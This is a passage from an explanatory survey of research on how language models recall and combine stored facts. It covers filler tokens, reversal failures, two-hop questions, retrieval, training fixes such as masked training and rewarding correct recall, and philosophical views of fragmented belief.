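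The model might also answer better in reasoning mode whatever the text contains, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. To check this, the researchers ran it in reasoning mode with "Let me think." written only once. The model did better when the phrase was repeated, so the length of the text matters in itself. On SimpleQA-Verified, scores rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

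### What filler can and cannot do

Filler gives the network more positions to work at, but it doesn't feed any result back to the first layer. It therefore increases how much work the network can do in parallel, but not how many steps it can do in sequence. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that filler lets some transformers solve problems they otherwise could not. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, find that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and enough filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

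Brauer and colleagues studied those extra positions by asking DeepSeek V3 for sums such as tungsten's atomic number plus carbon's, with a row of dots before the answer. The first number was easiest to detect at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still detectable but the sum was missing. So the model could recall two facts at the dots and still fail to combine them.

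The model's computation at the dots contributed to its answers. In a simpler task with one stored fact, the researchers copied the model's internal numbers at the dots from one question into another. In 13 per cent of cases, the model then gave the first question's answer to the second.

Filler doesn't help everywhere. *Think Fast* added up to 1,000 counting numbers after the question and found no overall effect across its benchmarks. Repeating the question moderately improved the performance of GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. The filler results may differ from those of Gekhman and colleagues because they put filler where the model normally reasons, while *Think Fast* put it in the user's message. The benchmarks also differ, and recalling an obscure fact may benefit more from parallel work than other tasks do.

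### Related facts, true and invented

Real reasoning does better than filler partly because it contains facts. Gekhman and colleagues took their list of recalled facts, removed those that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the model either in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its own reasoning. Both did much better than filler of similar length, so the extra tokens can't explain the effect. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with a list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning, which was far longer.

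When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king from its reasoning, put the other facts in the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model still named Birendra, but when filler replaced the facts, it named the seventh king. The researchers call this effect factual priming, after the finding in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. A simpler explanation for this example may be that a list of the first nine kings resembles the text from which the model learned the tenth, which makes his name easy to predict.

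Gemini recalls these facts from its own weights, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each fact with a web search. They then sorted the reasoning by whether it contained any false statement. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

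Difficult questions could cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still less likely to reach the right answer, but the difference was much smaller. The researchers plotted one success rate against the other and got lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. This is fairly weak evidence, because random error in the rates can also flatten a fitted line. Even a real difference would not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since the model may have been following a wrong line of reasoning in those attempts.

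Choosing among attempts might still be useful. In a simulation, answering only from reasoning whose facts were all true raised the model's expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. The simulation depends on having a web search to check the facts.

### Telling the benefits apart

An ordinary comparison between direct answers and written reasoning can't separate the three benefits. When a model writes "The person Russ is married to, Hay", it puts the bridge entity, Hay, into its own input, gets more tokens to compute with, and states a fact related to the answer.

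Shi supplied the bridge entity without adding any text. Inserting the representation that a model forms when it reads "Japan" roughly doubled accuracy on two-hop questions. Much of the benefit of writing the bridge entity therefore doesn't depend on the extra tokens.

Extra tokens alone help less with two-hop questions than written steps do. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4 still failed more than two-thirds of these questions when given filler tokens. The later Opus 4.5, when it could write out its steps, answered nearly every question in a set that included harder ones. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is large.

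Content also matters more than length in long mathematical reasoning. In one study, He and colleagues took reasoning that open models had written for competition-style problems and changed it before the model answered. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens kept the length the same but did as much damage, while shuffling whole sentences did no harm. The final answer apparently depends on the statements in the reasoning but very little on their order.

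Related facts can help with the first hop of a two-hop question. Recalling other facts about Russ may help the model retrieve his spouse's name, which it can then use to find the spouse's birthplace.

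## Which failures survive written reasoning, and does retrieval remove them?

Written reasoning leaves much of the reversal failure in place. A model can combine stored facts in writing only if it can recall each one in the direction the reasoning needs. A model that learned "Russ is married to Hay" can't recall Russ when asked who is married to Hay, so it can't start the reasoning. It can list possible people and check each one, but this works only for short lists. Written reasoning also fails when nothing in the question or the reasoning leads the model to recall a fact it needs. Retrieval removes the reversal failure in experiments that guarantee the right text is in the context, but a real system has to find that text first.

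### Sorting and comparing people

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li drew this boundary in *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), an earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series. They invented six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton and studied communications at MIT. In the main experiments, they trained a small model with the GPT-2 design on five versions of every biography, which differed in wording and sentence order. The model could then state almost everyone's birth date and the majors of 98 per cent of them.

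The researchers tested four uses of this knowledge:

- **Retrieval** asks for an attribute, such as Anya's birth date.
- **Classification** asks for a property of an attribute, such as whether Anya was born in an even month.
- **Comparison** asks how two people's attributes relate. For this, the researchers gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked whether Anya's major was luckier than Sabrina's.
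- **Inverse search** gives the attributes and asks for the person.

They fine-tuned the model on such questions about some of the people and tested it on others. It had been trained on these other people's biographies, but not on questions about them. The table shows the percentage of right answers after fine-tuning on 25,000 people. In the last column, the model wrote the relevant attributes before answering, for instance "October; September. No."

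| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Attributes written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the birth month even?** | 50.0 | 86.4 | 98.6 |
| **Who was born later in the year?** | 54.2 | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| **Whose major is luckier?** | 50.5 | 52.2 | 96.4 |
| **By how much is it luckier?** | 1.0 | 1.1 | 89.1 |

Classification is really a two-hop question, with the month as the bridge entity. The model has to go from Anya to October and from October to "even". Both steps run in the direction in which it learned them, so writing "October" splits the question into two easy ones. The remaining errors come mostly from writing the wrong month. With fewer training examples, the model wrote the right month 91 per cent of the time. If it guesses in the other 9 per cent, it should score

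0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5 per cent

and its actual score was 94.2.

Practice at writing out attributes before answering did not teach the model to answer without writing them. More practice at answering directly helped much more with months, of which there are only 12, than with majors. When Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger model, with data on 5 million people and questions about 2.5 million of them, the model picked the luckier major about 70 per cent of the time. They call this barely better than guessing, but that description fits the subtraction task better, where the model still scored only 1.2 per cent.

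Models sometimes needed written steps even to retrieve a stored fact. A model that could recite a full birth date often failed when asked for the year alone, because the year had always followed the month and day in its training text.

### Finding a person from a description

The same models scored close to zero on inverse search. The easiest of the ten versions tested gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name, which a random guess among the 400 possible names would get right 0.25 per cent of the time. Neither repeating the full name in every sentence of the biographies nor mixing the questions into pretraining helped. Accuracy rose only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name, so that the question no longer reversed the order in the text.

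Written steps don't help when the question gives Anya's birth date and university and asks for her name. The missing step is the name itself, and writing out the attributes only restates the question. Written steps can help when the question names Anya, because the missing step is then her birth month, which the model can recall from her name.

Ma and colleagues got a small model to answer half of its reversal questions by changing the training data, so Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier conclusion that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" was too strong. Written reasoning can also produce the answer if the stored facts allow another way to reach it.

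In 2023, GPT-4 could give the sentence that follows a given one in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time, but the sentence before it only 0.8 per cent of the time. Yet it could often give the preceding verse of the Bible by writing the number of the given verse, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. Online copies of the Bible print the numbers both before and after the verses, so GPT-4 had learned to recall each from the other, and every step followed the order of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents so that models can use the same method.

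In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented categories. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train it to reason in writing about the facts it had stored. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. It also did well on reversals that it could reach by chaining other facts. On "strict" reversals, which it could reach only by reversing a single sentence, it did much worse than with the data in its prompt.

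The skill carried over to a second set of invented categories, which the model had learned but never practised reasoning about. So the training taught a general way of using stored facts, although strict reversals were hard for the second set too.

### Listing candidates and checking each one

A model can still attempt a strict reversal without recalling any fact in reverse, by working forwards from possible answers. To find out who is married to Hay, it can write "Russ", recall whom Russ married, and check whether that person is Hay.

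In a second experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues encouraged the model to list people and recall facts about each one, this time using 120 invented celebrities. When asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, the model wrote down one celebrity after another with what each was known for. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, then went through more than fifteen others. It also reconsidered Hammond and one other person after already rejecting them. The researchers present this as a successful example.

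The method did better than fine-tuning without written reasoning, which failed even with 16 attempts at each question. But a single attempt was seldom right, and accuracy stayed well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. According to the researchers, this is because the model often misjudges whether a candidate fits, and it can't check a name it never proposes. To lessen the second problem, they had trained the model to produce random names from the set when asked, which is practice that models don't get for most stored facts.

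A simple calculation shows how the method depends on the number of candidates. Suppose there are n of them, the model tries them in random order without repeats, and it stops at the first one it accepts. It recognises the right person with probability s and wrongly accepts each other person with probability f. If j wrong candidates come first, it must reject all of them, which has probability (1 − f)^j, and then accept the right one. Averaging over every possible j from 0 to n − 1 gives

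P(right answer) = s × [1 − (1 − f)^n] / (n × f)

Let s be 0.9 and f be 0.01, so that the checks are fairly good, and let each check take 25 tokens.

| Candidates | Average tokens to reach the right name | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 140 | 86 per cent |
| **120** | 1,500 | 53 per cent |
| **1,000** | 12,500 | 9 per cent |
| **100,000** | 1.25 million | under 0.1 per cent |

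With 120 candidates, the search is feasible to run and works about half the time. With 1,000, it is still feasible but nearly always stops at the wrong person. With the 100,000 people in the biography experiment, it is infeasible to run and has virtually no chance of finding the right person. These assumptions are also generous, since the model in the Kraken example repeated itself.

A detail in the question can shorten the list of candidates. If the question specifies a free-diver and the model has read lists of free-divers, it can recall a few names and check only those. But a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son doesn't include the detail that he is a film star, so the candidates include everyone whose mother the model could name.

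### Facts that nothing calls up

A two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" makes clear which facts the model needs to look up, first the spouse and then the birthplace. Many requests don't indicate which facts they depend on. Suppose a model has learned that Hay is allergic to nuts, and a user asks it for a cake recipe for Hay's birthday. The model would answer correctly if asked about Hay's allergies, and it would leave out the almonds if its reasoning mentioned the allergy. But the request doesn't mention allergies, so the reasoning may go straight to the ingredients without considering Hay's allergy.

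Whether a cue works can depend on small details of wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented facts such as "The capital of X is Y." A model could complete "The capital of X is" but often failed on "- Capital of X:". To find out whether the model had learned the fact badly or had not learned to respond to the second wording, they trained two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages.

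In the first stage, both copies learned 1,000 capitals. One was trained only on statements, and the other on five forms, including questions and dialogue. In the second stage, both learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone. Both could complete the statements for over 99 per cent of the new facts tested. On the list form, "- Capital of X:", which was not in either copy's training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0 per cent and the copy trained on five forms scored 97.7 per cent.

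Both copies had the same training on the new facts, so the difference came from what the second had learned earlier about responding to requests. Training the first copy on the new facts for four times as long left its score at zero. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, the score on the list form was still 63.9 per cent, so the earlier facts did not have to be true.

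Jang and colleagues then examined the model's internal representation just before the answer, which they call the context state. When they replaced the state produced by the list form with the one produced by the statement, the copy that had scored zero got 96.3 per cent right. A state taken from a question about a different country worked nearly as well. The failing model had stored the facts but lacked a way to retrieve them that didn't depend on the particular fact.

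These models answered directly, so the experiment doesn't test written reasoning. But changing the list form to end in "is" raised accuracy to 94.8 per cent, which suggests that a model could prompt its own recall by restating the request as an unfinished sentence. A model that reasoned in some other wording might write a whole page and still not recall the fact. The problem may be milder in models with more pretraining, since Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60 per cent of the list questions without any special practice.

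Current reasoning models don't seem to search their stored knowledge as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added the phrase "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already reason in writing. Recall improved by an average of 0.8 percentage points over two sets of factual questions, while three of the models got slightly worse at mathematics. Ma and Hewitt take this to mean that training on mathematics and code taught the models to reason well about those subjects but not about what they remember. But the gain in recall is tiny, and the fourth model, GPT-5.2, improved at mathematics too, from 90.4 to 91.6 per cent.

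Ma and Hewitt's second experiment is more convincing. They rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for answering trivia questions correctly from memory. Its accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on new trivia questions, and from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on questions that people had typed into Google. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, it rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, which could be chance. The reasoning became slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in its quality. Often the trained model wrote the right answer sooner. It may have learned to respond to cues more reliably rather than to look for new ones.

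The facts that models still fail to recall tend to be obscure. In the tests on Wikipedia facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-read pages, against 99.5 per cent from the most-read. Without written reasoning, it could recall only 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had stored, against 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Written reasoning helped more with the obscure facts, but the strongest models still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts tested. A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two in each direction. Models could recall between 10 and 20 per cent of the facts only with written reasoning, so a model that chooses when to reason must also detect when its first answer isn't good enough.

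### What an ideal retriever restores

Retrieval brings back the original text, and a model can read the text in ways it never practised in training. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Latent learning*. The name comes from experiments, in the 1920s and later, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water there. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. The researchers argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and suggest that people and animals have it partly because they remember particular episodes.

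They trained transformers from scratch on four kinds of task:

- **Reversals.** The models learned 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The test asked for those 200 reversals.
- **Codebooks.** A codebook is a table for replacing symbols with other symbols. The models saw every codebook's full table, but for some codebooks they never saw certain entries in use. The test was to encode a message made only of those entries, without the table in the prompt.
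- **Categories.** These were nonsense-word facts like those in the earlier study of Gemini, with 64 possible answers to each question.
- **Mazes.** The models learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. The test was to find the other five, which they had often passed.

The codebook task shows that the failure isn't only about word order. The model could recite a table correctly, and could encode a message when the table was in its prompt. Without the table in the prompt, it scored close to zero on the unused entries.

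The researchers then gave the models what they call oracle retrieval, placing at least one document with the necessary information in the context for each question. In most tasks, they also added a few irrelevant documents chosen at random. With oracle retrieval, the models did very well on both reversals and codebooks. Adding only irrelevant documents did not produce a similar improvement, so the improvement came from the content of the relevant documents.

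The gains from retrieval were smaller on categories and in the mazes. On categories, the ordinary model already did fairly well when it could guess from association. Retrieval helped more when the researchers weakened those associations, but the gain was still modest. In the mazes, models with retrieval found the unpractised objects more often than models without it, but still much less often than they found the practised ones. A retrieved record of an earlier walk doesn't contain the new route, so the model has to work that out.

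Retrieval also needed the right training. In the reversal task, one training document in eight stated a relation in both directions, which let the model practise reversing a fact it had just read. Without those documents, the model with oracle retrieval got only about 12 per cent of the test questions right, even though a sentence in its context implied the answer. On the codebook task, without similar practice, it scored about 6 per cent. Large language models get much of this practice from ordinary text.

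### When the system has to find the text itself

Unlike an oracle, a real retrieval system has to work out which of its stored documents is relevant. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left that problem out, but they expect it to limit how much retrieval can restore in practice.

Retrieval is clearly a better remedy for reversal failures than written reasoning, provided that someone has stored the text. A search for "Hay" finds the sentence "Russ is married to Hay" as readily as a search for "Russ" does, because the index lists the sentence under both names. One search of a database of 100,000 biographies can return everyone born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, whereas a model relying on its weights would have to write over a million tokens to find them.

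Retrieval is harder for two-hop questions. The sentence "Hay was born in Showing" shares almost no words with "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so a search based on the question may miss it. The system can search for Russ, read that his spouse is Hay, write that down and then search for Hay. It needs written reasoning to choose the next search, and any mistake carries into later steps.

Suppose a search finds the right document with probability r, and the model uses it correctly with probability u. If the model can't answer without the document, its accuracy on one fact is r × u. An oracle always supplies the right document, so r is 1 and the experiment measures only u. A model with u = 0.95 then gets 95 per cent. If r falls to 0.7, the same model gets 66.5 per cent. On a two-hop question that needs two separate searches, it gets about 44 per cent (0.665 × 0.665).

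Even u may be lower in practice, because the irrelevant documents in *Latent learning* were random and so probably easy to ignore. A search engine's wrong results tend to resemble the right one, such as a page about a different person called Hay.

The cake recipe is the hardest case. If the allergy is in a database, the system still has to search for it, and a model whose reasoning never mentions allergies has no more reason to search for one than to recall it. The system could automatically search for every name in a request, which would work if Hay appears in ten documents, since the model could read them all. If Hay appears in ten thousand, the system has to select the document about the nut allergy when neither the request nor the reasoning has mentioned nuts.

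## Can training join the facts inside the weights?

Training can make a model reverse a fact or combine two facts in a single pass, but usually only for facts that the added training covered. Written reasoning doesn't change the weights, so a model that has just worked out where Russ's spouse was born can fail again the next time it has to answer directly. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the network's design (looped models), the loss (self-distillation), the training text, the training task or the reward. Rewarding correct recall gave the clearest gains on facts absent from the training, but it improved the recall of single facts, not the ability to combine them.

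### Right answers and shared records

A model that can answer both "Whom did Russ marry?" and "Who is married to Hay?" may store the marriage as one record or as two, one for each direction. If it has two records and the fact changes, correcting only one would leave the other wrong. The same thing happens when an office lists its staff by name and again by room number, and someone who moves is updated on only one list.

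Researchers need more than accuracy to tell which kind of record a model has. They can look inside the network for a representation that both questions use. They can also test the model on facts that the added training left out. A model that had learned a general way of joining facts should be able to join those too.

### Nine kinds of added text

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The biographies were like those used by Allen-Zhu and Li, but also gave each person a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training data also included text that composed two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. The held-out group had only biographies. Everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group, so held-out people never served as bridge entities in the composed text.

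The researchers tried nine kinds of added text. Some used ordinary sentences, and some used triples, a database format that lists an entity, a relation and another entity. Some named the bridge entity ("Ada's friend, Ben, was born in May") and some left it out ("Ada's friend was born in May"). The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, then fine-tuned them on questions about three-quarters of the first group. For five of the nine kinds of text, the table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct for the remaining quarter and for the held-out group.

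| Added text | Two-hop, people in composed text | Two-hop, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single facts as triples** | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| **Sentences naming the bridge** | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| **Sentences omitting the bridge** | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| **Triples omitting the bridge** | 71 | 1 | 40 |
| **Sentences and triples, with and without the bridge** | 76 | 1 | 82 |

None of the nine kinds helped with the held-out people. Some also made the model forget single facts about them, probably because composed text made up 70 per cent of the training mixture. But forgetting can't explain the failure, because in the last row the model would know both facts for about two-thirds of the held-out questions (0.82 × 0.82), yet it answered only 1 per cent correctly. A Llama-style model of the same size, trained on triples that omitted the bridge, kept 99 per cent of the held-out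 group's single facts and still scored 1 per cent on two-hop questions.

The 76 per cent figure is also weak evidence of reasoning. The added text already included statements that combined facts about those same people, so the model may have recalled one of these statements instead of working out the answer. Even for those people, its accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 per cent. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method of combining facts.

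### Moving a fact to a different position

Karmim and colleagues argue that a model can't combine facts about people who never appear in training text that combines facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a way around this limit in a simpler setting. They trained an eight-layer network on symbols for 200 entities and 20 relations. They took the task from a 2024 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues, in which 95 per cent of the facts appear in two-hop examples and the other 5 per cent appear only alone. With that training, the network's accuracy at combining the facts that appeared only alone stayed near zero.

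Venuto and Venuto then added a second copy of every fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moved the fact's symbols to where the second step of a two-hop question takes place:

| | First position | Second position | Third position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-hop question** | Russ | spouse | birthplace | Showing |
| **Ordinary fact** | Hay | birthplace | | Showing |
| **Shifted fact** | placeholder | Hay | birthplace | Showing |

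In the two-hop question, the second position is where the network can first work out that the spouse is Hay. In the shifted fact, the name "Hay" is already at that position. After long training on this mixture, the network perfectly combined the facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example.

The method failed if the practised facts had no shifted copies, or if the training left out the two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the shifted format to the skill of combining facts, and that the unpractised facts benefit because they share that format. They measured only accuracy, so they don't know whether the network's upper layers had learned to look up the unpractised facts.

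A fact therefore doesn't always need its own two-hop examples, but it did need its own shifted copy. The network was only partly successful when some of the unpractised facts lacked one. On a larger set, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on unpractised facts was still imperfect when training ended. It is also unclear how to apply the method to ordinary sentences, which have no fixed position for a bridge entity.

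### Filling in either end of a fact

A more general repair for reversal is to change what the model has to predict. Masked training blanks out part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it. "Russ is married to Hay" can become "____ is married to Hay", which makes "Russ" the answer.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether two models could reverse facts that had appeared in training in only one direction. BERT-Large reads the text on both sides of a blank, while Gemma 3 4B reads only from left to right. For Gemma, they put the sentence with the blank before the complete sentence and trained the model to predict the complete one. BERT-Large reversed 86.4 per cent of the facts about invented celebrities and 60.2 per cent of the nonsense comparisons. Gemma reversed 45.0 and 16.7 per cent. Ordinary training left accuracy near zero.

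The researchers then repeated the training but blanked out only the relation and the second entity, never the first. Accuracy on reversals fell to 0 per cent for both kinds of fact. So masked training helps with facts whose reversed sentence never appears, but only if the model has had to fill in the entity that the reverse question asks for.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether masked training had produced a single record by comparing the network's internal activity when it answered a question and its reverse. Across 20 facts, the two patterns of activity were far apart. The researchers then tested whether the network had a consistent way of converting one pattern into the other. They subtracted the reverse pattern from the forward one, subtracted the patterns of different facts from each other, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart.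 The probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts in Gemma, and in BERT-Large it mainly confused them with two facts about the same entity. The researchers take this as a sign that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

A linear probe can only detect patterns that a weighted sum of the activity would reveal, so it could miss a more complicated connection between the two directions, as the researchers acknowledge. They also recorded the activity just before the network produced its answer, which is "Hay" for one question and "Russ" for the other. The patterns could differ at that point even if both answers came from a common record.

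*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers one explanation of how separate entries could work. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks in any order. In the paper's one-layer version, seeing "Hay" adds this amount to the score for "Russ" as the missing word:

α × Y(Russ, Hay)

In the theory, Y(Russ, Hay) is a stored number for how strongly "Hay" supports "Russ", and α is the attention from the blank to "Hay". Moving the blank from the start of the sentence to the end changes α but not Y, so training on "____ is married to Hay" also helps with "Hay is married to ____". But when the model recalls Hay from Russ, it uses a separate number, Y(Hay, Russ).

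### Telling a model that Alice is Alice

Ma and colleagues kept ordinary next-token training and added an identity bridge, which consists of statements that lead from a name back to itself. They paired names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on question-and-answer versions of these statements:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice".
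- "The name of Bob is Bob".

The last two add no information, but with them the model could name Bob's wife about half the time.

The researchers prove that a similar recipe works in a one-layer transformer. A simplified case with one couple shows the idea. The table gives the strength with which a name in the question supports each possible answer:

| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
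|---|---|---|
| **Answer "Alice"** | 1 | x |
| **Answer "Bob"** | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left is the marriage fact, and the other two 1s come from the identity statements. No training statement sets x, the reverse fact. But in this setting, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

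√(4 + (1 − x)²)

This falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so training raises x and the model learns the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the smallest table has a 1 for the marriage fact and zeros everywhere else, so the model does not learn the reverse fact.

When x is 1, the two rows are identical. A network could then represent the couple with one internal unit that responds to either name, which would be close to a shared record. But when the question names Bob, the table gives "Bob" as much support as "Alice", so the network has to use the word "wife" to choose between them. Llama sometimes answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it had formed a single unit for the couple.

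The recipe was also fragile. Replacing the second statement with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" left reversal accuracy at zero. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were one-token numbers, but 10 per cent with three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that models have more trouble reversing facts about entities with longer names.

Every couple in the test had its own identity statements, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would spread to couples without them. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" also comes close to stating the reverse fact, because it teaches the model to answer "Alice" after a description of Bob. Lin and colleagues first proposed the identity bridge for two-hop questions. When Venuto and Venuto adapted it to their harder task and removed all the two-hop examples, their network scored zero.

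### Training a model on its own inferences

Models reason better about text in their prompt, so they can also write out what follows from a new fact and then be trained on the result. Lampinen and colleagues repaired reversals this way. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues had earlier tried it on a wider range of tasks in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). They named their method after the deductive closure of a set of statements, which is everything that follows from them. They had Llama 2 7B write implications of each new fact and discard those that didn't fit the fact, then fine-tuned the model on the rest.

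Accuracy on reversed facts about celebrities' parents rose from 2.2 to 48.3 per cent. It rose much less on facts linking people to their descriptions, from 3.7 to 10.7 per cent in one direction and from 3.0 to 15.7 per cent in the other. The researchers used general instructions, and note that instructions written for reversals could trivially have produced all the test answers.

The method also helped with multi-hop questions about changed facts. With ten changes, the best version answered 41.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 0.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 changes, the figures were 15.4 and 4.1 per cent. Writing out every implication in advance gets harder as facts accumulate, because 1,000 facts can form almost a million ordered pairs, even if most pairs have no useful connection.

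In these tests, the model had written implications for every new fact that the questions concerned. A separate experiment tested Llama on claims outside its added training. Llama wrote 93 claims, expanded them into 586 statements and trained on the ones it judged true or false. Its accuracy at checking the test claims rose from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent, but training on the original 93 claims alone raised it to 80.0 per cent. Most of the gain may therefore have come from practice at judging claims, with the implications adding little.

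*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tested training on self-generated data, using 75 invented news items. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model must then work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The larger Qwen 2.5 models usually answered such questions correctly when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone.

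The best remedy was for the model to write questions about each news item, answer them with the item in its prompt, and then train on the questions and answers without the item. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then came close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. They gained less on scientific discoveries, sports records and world events. The models had to apply the news to answer the test questions, so they learned to do more than repeat it. But they had generated 1,024 training conversations for every item in the test, and the experiment doesn't show a gain on items without such text. The models could also write long responses before choosing an answer, so these scores don't measure reasoning in a single pass.

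Park and colleagues found that the models learned almost nothing when the news item stayed in front of each question during training. They call this effect contextual shadowing. The model can already predict the answer from the item, so the loss is small and the weights hardly change. The same effect may explain why sentences that named the bridge entity didn't help in Karmim and colleagues' experiment. After reading "Ada's friend, Ben, was born in", a model can predict the month from "Ben" without connecting the month to Ada.

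### Rewarding correct recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to single-fact questions. The model answered without written reasoning, and its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They removed any test question about a fact in the training questions, so that the test would measure recall of other facts.

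Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, from 30 to 46 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23 to 37 for OLMo 2 7B and from 21 to 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning on the correct answers brought much smaller gains or none. Reinforcement learning made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer to reward.

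Since the training had supplied none of the tested facts, the models must already have stored many of the answers. Yang and colleagues checked this by sampling 128 answers to each question before training. Of the questions a model initially got wrong, training corrected about 52 per cent of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6 to 13 per cent of those where it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts at each question, the original models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones, so training had mostly made the models more likely to give stored answers on the first attempt.

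Better recall raises the limit on how many two-hop questions a model can answer with written reasoning. If both facts were as hard to recall as the answers to Natural Questions, and recalling one were independent of recalling the other, Llama would recall both in about 9 per cent of cases before training (0.30 × 0.30) and 21 per cent afterwards (0.46 × 0.46). But training on single-fact questions gives it no practice at combining two facts in a direct answer.

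## Can a single agent hold its knowledge in separate pieces?

People often hold their knowledge in pieces, in the sense that they can use a fact for one task but not for another. We still regard each of them as one person. Philosophers disagree about whether the pieces are parts of the mind or just a way of describing uneven behaviour, and about what makes someone with divided beliefs a single agent. Being a single agent can't require complete consistency, because probably no human being is completely consistent.

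### One map for everything

Philosophers usually model a person's beliefs as a single body of information. *Seeing and believing* (Egan, 2008) describes this unified picture as one in which the beliefs are consistent, include everything that follows from them, and guide everything the person deliberately does. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and on this picture each person has one map.

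One way to make this exact uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Let B be the set of worlds that a person has not ruled out, and P the set of worlds where some claim is true. The person believes the claim if it is true in every world in B. Now suppose the claim entails a second one, which is true in the set of worlds Q. Then every world in P is also in Q, and

B ⊆ P ⊆ Q

So the person already believes the second claim, without having to work it out.

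People aren't certain of every logical truth, but standard decision theory assumes they are, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note. Under the standard assumption, Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking at the note would be wasted effort.

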